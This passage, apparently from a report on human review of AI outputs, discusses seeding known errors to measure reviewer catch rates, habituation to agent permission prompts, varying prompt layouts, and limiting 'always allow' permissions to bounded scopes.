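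In the invented queue, adding 50 seeded errors to the 1,000 items would raise the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 9.5%. At 9 seconds an item, reviewing them would take seven and a half minutes, plus the time to read the feedback. The employer could also measure the catch rate directly. If a reviewer caught 25 of the 50, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so one queue could reveal a large drop in the catch rate but not a small one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance, and reviewers might then focus on recognising the tests.

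### Changing how prompts look

If habituation is the main cause, a new layout or colour should restore attention for a while. Ancker and colleagues consider this remedy, but they did not find the pattern it is meant to correct, since responses to their new reminders did not decline over time. None of the studies of alerts or agents described here tested a change of appearance on its own. Reviewers also need time to learn each new layout, so frequent changes would slow them down.

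It seems more useful to make a prompt look different when the item itself is different. Most programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues already gave closer attention to requests to delete files, so a distinct layout for deletions would support that habit. In content moderation, a cue that contradicts the verdict, such as the football club's match fixtures, could appear in its own colour.

Removing repeated prompts is better supported, at least by the hospital results. But a simple "always allow" button can remove too many. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used such a button just to get rid of prompts. The system tested there limits each standing permission to a specific boundary, and the agent has to ask again to go beyond it. A standing permission is also reasonable only while the error rate stays low. Physicians in the heart-sound trial kept deferring to an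 AI after it had begun to fail.

An employer could use seeded errors to find out which explanation applies to its own reviewers. Late in a shift, it could randomly give some reviewers a break, show others a new layout, tell a third group that errors had recently become more common, and leave the rest alone. The warning would have to be true, but the employer could make it true by seeding more errors. Each group would need as many wrong outputs as each layout in the earlier comparison, roughly eight queues with 50 seeded errors each.
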